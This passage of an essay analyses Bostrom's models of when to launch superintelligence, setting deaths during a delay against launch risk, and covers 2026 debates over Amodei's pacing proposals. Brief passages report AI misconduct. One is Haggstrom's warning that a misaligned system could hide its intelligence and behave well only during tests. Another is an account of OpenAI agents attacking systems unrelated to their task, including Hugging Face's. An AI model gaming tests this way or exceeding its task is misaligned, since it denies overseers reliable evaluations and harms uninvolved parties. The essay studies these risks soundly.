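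Bostrom also asks what people should do if they can shorten Phase 1. Suppose a launch would normally become possible in five years and the initial risk is 20 per cent. The best plan is to get the capability immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years sooner. If the risk is 95 per cent, people should instead let Phase 1 take the full five years and then pause for another five. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the point where they could launch and then take their time.

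Moving quickly helps only if the pause follows. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, developers who get the capability at once and pause for 1.3 years launch at a risk of about 26 per cent. If they skip the pause, they launch at 50 per cent, which is worse than the roughly 39 per cent they would face if they took the full five years to get there and then launched without a pause. Bostrom thinks company leaders or governments may be able to choose the length of the pause more freely than the length of Phase 1, which depends on technical difficulty and competition. But the same competition could make it hard for anyone to pause.

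The model also assumes that the only loss from hurrying through Phase 1 is the safety research that would have happened in those years. If a rushed project produced a system that was harder to understand, or left too few trained people to study it, the rapid gains at the start of the pause would be smaller, and hurrying would be less attractive even if everyone kept to the plan.

### If people stop dying so fast

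If a cure for ageing came before superintelligence, waiting would lead to far fewer deaths. Bostrom gives the example of a 90 per cent fall in age-related decline within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safety research with about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would bring now.

He also models a case in which mortality falls to about 0.07 per cent a year, the level he expects after a successful launch, as soon as a launch becomes possible. If a launch is possible now and the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With an 80 per cent risk, it rises from 6.3 to 18 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3, these pauses would be 14.9 and 33.8 years. If mortality instead doubled to 5 per cent a year, perhaps because weaker AI had helped people make biological weapons, the best pause at an 80 per cent risk would be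 2.6 years.

These results also show how the exaggerated death rate affects the advice to pause briefly. The actual rate of 0.76 per cent is between the 2.5 per cent in the main model and the 0.07 per cent in this one, but much closer to the lower rate. At a 50 per cent initial risk and a 3 per cent discount rate, the best pause should therefore be between 1.3 and 6.3 years.

People who expect a cure soon have more to lose from a bad launch, even before the cure arrives. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, makes an early version of this point. It agrees that a person-affecting view probably favours speeding up many technologies as things stand. But it argues that once there is a modest chance of greatly extending life by particular means, people with that view should start to fear existential risk again.

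### Testing before the launch

In the models so far, people know the launch risk. Bostrom then supposes that they don't, and that when a launch becomes possible they consider seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails a test 30 per cent of the time. After each result, people revise their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working.

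Suppose people think a system is equally likely to carry a 5 per cent or an 80 per cent risk. Passing a test lowers the chance that it is the dangerous kind from 50 to about 17 per cent, while failing raises it to 94 per cent. But the tests are poor at telling moderate risks apart, since a system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 per cent risk passes eight times in ten.

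Testing can delay a launch or bring it forward. Bostrom finds that if a launch is already possible and research removes 5 per cent of the risk per year in the third stage, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. If research removes 10 per cent a year in that stage, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.23 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. People are better off in both cases because they can launch early when the results are good and hold back when they are bad. They would lose this benefit if they had already decided to launch whatever the results.

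The model assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. Haggstrom warns in *Full speed ahead!*, an essay critical of Bostrom's paper, that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its misalignment and its intelligence. He sees signs that present AI systems are beginning to have the awareness needed to do this. If a dangerous system recognised the tests and behaved well during them, it would pass as often as a safe one. People would then learn nothing about the risk from a run of good results, but might still be persuaded to launch.

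### Whose lives should count for more

The best launch date differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and healthy, because they have less to lose and some of them won't live long enough to see a safer launch.

Age alone makes a very large difference to how long someone should want to wait. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the yearly risk of death that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everybody. They lose almost nothing by waiting another year, so they should wait as long as they are young and research is still reducing the launch risk. Suppose an 80-year-old has a 6 per cent chance of dying within the year. If research removes 10 per cent of the launch risk each year, the 80-year-old should want to launch once that risk is below about 36 per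 cent.

Prioritarian moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this usually favours an earlier date, although he gives no figures. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, so giving them priority doesn't reverse the result.

The effect of age depends on what makes someone badly off. If people are badly off when they have few years left, the old get priority and the best date moves earlier. If they are badly off when they have lived only a few years so far, the young get priority and the date moves later. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30, and the only dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has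 the stronger claim.

He prefers to ask how long a person's whole life will be if nobody builds superintelligence. In rich countries, this favours an earlier launch, because young people can expect decades of medical progress to help them live longer than those who are old today. In poor countries the result is less clear, because many newborns die early. But one could also compare how long people's lives would be if a launch failed. The people with the shortest lives would then be the children it killed, and a prioritarian might think protecting them should come first.

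Another possibility is that about 70 years is enough for anyone, so that dying earlier is bad but living much longer adds little, which would make the best date considerably later. Bostrom replies that people may think this only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that many old people value the time they have left, though it doesn't show that they would value another thousand years.

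People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren might accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Whether 97 per cent is an acceptable risk

The most disputed number in the paper is the 97 per cent from its simplest model. Bostrom defines the launch risk as the probability that AI causes human extinction, but adds in a footnote that it could also mean the expected share of the population that dies.

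A reader on LessWrong objected that the footnote undermines the argument. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of all people and give the rest another 1,400 years each. The simplest model treats this the same as a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies. Most people would find the first deal horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the second is worse, because the first leaves survivors who can have children and continue what people value.

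Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simplest model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy if the risk were below that level, and it leaves out diminishing value and how benefits are distributed. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results were the same. Some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which would count against a deal that gave a few people centuries of life and killed the rest.

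His answer is fair for the simplest model. But according to the paper's abstract, "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and the reader replied that the later models often leave a high risk too. In the basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. The reader would have the same objection to a deal that was certain to kill 32 per cent of people.

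The objection shows that life expectancy leaves out something most people care about, but not that the calculations are wrong. The same reader considered people with a modest concern for future people, who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50 per cent risk, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would halve the risk at launch to about 16 per cent.

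Bostrom told critics on LessWrong that, all things considered, he would not endorse the person-affecting view, on which only existing people matter. He thought it was worth working out because it might be one part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom objects that this kind of defence lets Bostrom disown the conclusions whenever someone challenges them, while the paper still encourages AI companies to hurry. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before one that includes future generations.

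Haggstrom also argues that the models measure people's well-being when they should measure people's preferences. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1 per cent chance of being killed in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, but if he is right, the diminishing value of extra years can't explain the refusal. Someone who refused for that reason would have to value another 1,400 years of life hardly more than another 40. People who refuse are more likely to be thinking of their children or humanity's future, or to doubt that anyone could keep the promise of such a long life.

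Haggstrom also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Such a vote would probably set a later date than the optimum in Bostrom's models, even if people voted purely in their own interest. Old people account for a large share of the world's deaths, so a typical voter's chance of dying in the next year is well below the average of 0.76 per cent. Suppose it is 0.3 per cent, and research removes 10 per cent of the launch risk each year. That voter should want to wait until the risk has fallen to about 2 per cent, whereas launching at about 6 per cent would give people now alive the most years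 in total.

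## Do the deaths justify opposing a pause in AI development today?

In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that were "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" a "form of murder", and named car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as causes of death that AI could fix.

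His examples concern AI of every kind. A good automatic driver could prevent car crashes without being superintelligent, and none of his three causes of death is ageing, where a superintelligence would matter most. So his claim has to hold even for a slowdown that doesn't affect ordinary AI.

"Murder" is also the wrong word, since a politician who votes for a slowdown is trying to prevent deaths. Someone who agrees with de Grey that letting people die is as bad as killing them might still accept the accusation, but would have to apply it to developers too. If a company launched superintelligence a year early and so raised the risk of the launch killing everyone by one percentage point, it would cause 82 million expected deaths, compared with about 62 million deaths during a year's delay. When the manifesto appeared, Fortune (2023) similarly asked about the lives that AI might end, and whether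 anybody was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, the head of one of the leading AI companies asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still accepted much of the case for speed. He believed that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wrote that he felt the urgency personally because he had survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years earlier.

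Two developments had persuaded Amodei. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them. Companies would keep training models throughout. He thought that if this gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability, and researchers used the time well,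 the risk would fall greatly.

Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models. His view is close to Shane Legg's old point that some safety research becomes possible only as AI advances. It also resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later, except that Bostrom would pause once developers had a system they could launch, and Amodei wanted to slow down before then.

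Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Dario Amodei's call for a slower AI race, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The politicians who rejected the idea mostly talked about China. President Trump said that whoever won with AI would win, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned of losing the race, as The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) objects that governments would dictate the pace of innovation and that large companies could bear the cost of new rules more easily than small ones.

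The deaths played a larger part in Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (2026), which argued that a slowdown could harm patients through missed insights and delayed diagnoses. Like Bostrom, wolajacy argued that "if no one builds it, everyone dies" in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. That argument counts against Amodei's proposal only if slowing down now would mean never building superintelligence.

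### How many lives the slowdown would cost

If Amodei's slowdown delayed superintelligence by two years, about 124 million people would die in the meantime. If the launch risk were 10 per cent, the delay would have to cut it by at least 1.4 percentage points to save more people now alive than it lost. If the delay cut the risk by a quarter, to 7.5 per cent, about 90 million more of them would survive, on average, than with an immediate launch.

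Several people close to the industry put the danger at 10 per cent or higher. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, gave odds above 10 per cent that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, estimates 10 to 20 per cent over three decades. These are personal judgements about periods of years, not a single launch. But if the risk at launch were 20 per cent, a two-year delay would have to lower it by only 1.2 percentage points to offset the deaths during the delay. If the risk were 70 per cent, a reduction of less than half a point would be enough.

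Someone who counts only the living can still consistently oppose the delay. They might think the launch risk is already below about 1.5 per cent, so that two years of deaths would outweigh the benefit of removing it completely. Or they might think two years of research would achieve almost nothing, though the number of deaths is not evidence for either belief.

Amodei's more detailed proposals would delay superintelligence by much less than two years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would meanwhile try a 14-day wait of its own. It had also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

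In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimated how long each measure in the first three rows below would delay powerful AI. For the two waiting periods, the estimates are delays to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The last two columns are calculated using the current death toll and the break-even formula for people now alive, with each delay treated as a delay to superintelligence.

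| Measure | Delay | Deaths during the delay | Reduction needed in a 10% launch risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay at Anthropic | 2–3 days | 340,000–510,000 | 0.005 points |
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 4 weeks | 4.8 million | 0.05 points |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | 3.5–5 months | 18–26 million | 0.2–0.3 points |
| Amodei's "extra year" | 1 year | 62 million | 0.7 points |
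| A ten-year slowdown | 10 years | 600 million | 7.1 points |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. He also generously assumes that the longer waiting period begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The six-week delay gains only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues.

Olle Haggstrom, who had accused Bostrom of encouraging haste, thought the 14-day wait was absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Haggstrom, 2026), he supposed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. A 14-day wait for each generation would then give people 84 more days. He compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he should stop.

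The value of a short slowdown depends on how quickly careful work reduces the risk. Amodei rejects the idea that the risks of AI are fixed, and says that the right choices can make them "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Amodei gives no argument for this. Mowshowitz agreed that careless developers can make matters worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of present systems, but he considered even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

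Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, and expects that making the risk very small will take many years. The daily deaths are a far more serious objection to his position than to Amodei's. If "many years" means ten, about 7 per cent of the people now alive would die during the wait, and somewhat more as they grew older. A launch risk of 10 per cent would have to fall below 3 per cent to offset those deaths, while a risk of 50 per cent would only have to fall to 46 per cent. People who think the risk is moderate could therefore consistently support Amodei's extra year and oppose a decade's pause.

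### Slowing general AI and slowing medical AI

Townhall complains that the political debate lumps every kind of AI together. A program that helps a radiologist spot a growth in the lung has little in common with a model that can attack computer networks. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI. One of the newest reads recordings of the heart's electrical activity and detects heart attacks that the usual criteria miss. People could die within months if such a device were held back, whatever one believes about superintelligence.

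The size of that loss is harder to establish. Townhall cites a finding that a quarter of Medicare patients in hospital suffered harm in a single month, and that reviewers judged 43 per cent of that harm preventable. Hospitals therefore have a great deal to improve, but the finding does not establish how much of the harm AI would prevent.

Amodei's proposals would not affect most of these devices. His law would apply only to frontier companies, and the waiting period would restrict how they use a new model to build more capable ones. As he words it, the rule would not stop a biologist from using the same model to look for a drug. Diario TI adds that companies could use the model for safety work during the wait.

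Other proposals also aim at general AI. The 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Abdul El-Sayed, an epidemiologist running for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). How much medical work his pause would interrupt would depend on how legislators defined "advanced". Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the longest halt, would let narrow medical systems continue.

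No such line would be perfectly clean, because the most capable general models are also becoming research tools. Townhall points out that OpenAI had just published a case study on finding antibiotics with such a model, and that Anthropic set up biology laboratories days after calling for a slowdown. Amodei would also let regulators block a model that passed certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. If that model could have helped find a drug, patients would wait longer for the drug. Researchers would still have the previous model, so they would lose only what the new one could have added.

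A legal exemption might not protect medical AI from public alarm. Townhall warns that frightening talk about AI will put off patients, doctors, hospitals and investors. Doctors did not seem put off in March 2026, when 76 per cent of physicians told the American Medical Association that AI offered advantages in patient care, up from 65 per cent a few years before. But that survey came before the alarm of September and did not ask about superintelligence.

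### Who may accept the risk

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". El-Sayed took up the complaint, arguing that the world's richest corporations should not control such a risk when greed drives their incentives. Both objected to who makes the decision, and could do so even if the odds were good.

A defender of speed can answer that a slowdown also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, such as cancer patients who would die during a two-year delay. If every risky choice required everyone's consent, governments couldn't permit the launch of superintelligence or delay it.

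But the two choices differ in ways that matter for consent. A company that launches superintelligence creates a new danger for people who had no part in the decision, and a failed launch can't be undone, whereas a government that delays it leaves people with the dangers they already face and can end the delay when circumstances change. That difference is less comforting to someone who will die before the delay ends, because the decision is permanent for them too.

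Letting the public decide takes time, and obtaining the worldwide majority that Haggstrom asks for would take more than a few months. Haggstrom had earlier criticised Amodei for ending an essay on AI's risks with "We have no time to lose", but Amodei now gives public deliberation as one reason to slow down. The objection from consent therefore supports at least a short delay, even for people who would eventually vote for a launch.

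Critics of the slowdown doubt that it would be democratic either. *The Blaze* warns that an international agreement would let foreign governments restrict what Americans build and what their AI systems may say. *National Review* suggests that Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government protected their companies from competitors. These are good reasons to look closely at who writes the rules. But they don't show that the companies should decide alone, and a company that can help write the rules would probably have plenty of influence even if there were no rules.

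### What people want for themselves and others

Haggstrom guesses that most people would refuse even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. One could reply that they are confused about their own interests, and that a developer who launched early would be giving them what they would want if they thought clearly. Haggstrom calls this paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he objects to offering people longer lives at a high risk of killing them all.

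Bostrom accepts that what people say they want may differ from the policy that comes out best in his models. People may disagree with him about the risk, care about future generations, misunderstand their own interests or give the answer that sounds respectable. These possibilities make opinion polls hard to interpret. Asking people only whether they support a pause would not show what they would give up for one. To test Haggstrom's guess, pollsters would have to specify a chance of extinction, the years of life people might gain and the length of the wait.

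Most people also want some of their family to survive, which Bostrom doesn't account for when he says that the wishes of the old and the young for their families roughly cancel out. If a grandmother dies during a delay, her grandchildren are still alive. A failed launch kills them all and prevents any later descendants. Someone who thinks losing the whole family is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should accept a longer delay than the one that maximizes expected years of life.

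Old and sick people have the strongest case for building superintelligence quickly, but unlike a patient who chooses a risky operation, they would be accepting the risk on everyone's behalf. Their urgent need gives them a strong claim to research money, places in trials and any medical AI that is safe to use. It is much less clear that this need entitles them to put healthy children at risk.

That does not justify assuming that old people have little interest in living longer. In the study Bostrom cites of hospital patients aged 80 or over, patients were consistently less willing to give up some of their remaining life for better health than the people making decisions for them believed. A year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the wishes of the old would also give some to the interests of the people they love, who are mostly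 younger and better off with a later launch, though he considers this effect slight.

### How a pause could go wrong

Even someone who would like superintelligence to arrive later might oppose a particular pause. Bostrom writes that nobody can set the arrival date directly. The ideal date may be impossible to achieve, or the only ways of achieving it may risk a much worse one. He therefore says that his models don't by themselves imply a policy, and warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The dangers he lists include a temporary pause becoming permanent, work shifting to less scrupulous developers, and a sudden jump in AI ability when research resumes.

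Wolajacy gives an economic reason to fear a permanent stop. In this account, AI progress depends on better chips and growing investment, and investment depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors away, and their money would be hard to bring back, leaving only the slow improvement of chips. Katja Grace finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she argues that if the technology is as good as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares those who worry about restarting to somebody on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again.

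Both could be right, because a long loss of investment need not be permanent. A gap of twenty years would hardly matter for possible future people, but it would matter greatly for people now alive, about 14 per cent of whom would die. If a one-year pause has a 10 per cent chance of turning into a twenty-year one, the expected number of deaths rises from 62 million to about 170 million. The pause then has to cut a launch risk of 10 per cent by about 1.9 percentage points instead of 0.7 (ignoring any further research during the longer pause). That is a strong reason to prefer measures that don't drive investors away. Amodei's may be among them, as Anthropic's shares began trading about two months after he called for a slowdown.

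The second danger is why Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The blogger Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If China's developers kept working and were less careful, a long American pause might increase both the deaths and the launch risk.

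Rivals create a similar problem for a single company. Haggstrom thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying it, whatever its competitors do. He supports a campaign for laboratories to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against that strategy. A company that stopped alone would delay superintelligence by no more than its lead, so most of the benefit would have to come from persuading others to follow.

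A sudden jump is most likely if developers stop one activity and save up improvements in another. Haggstrom's figure of 84 days assumes this doesn't happen during the waits. Lifland would reduce the danger by limiting how much computing power companies use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models whose capabilities get too far ahead of safety.

Lifland also proposes a pause that would not give China the lead. He thinks the United States should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Developers would not build the most dangerous systems until researchers were highly confident they knew how to do so safely. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind, while their government tried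 to slow China down by other means.
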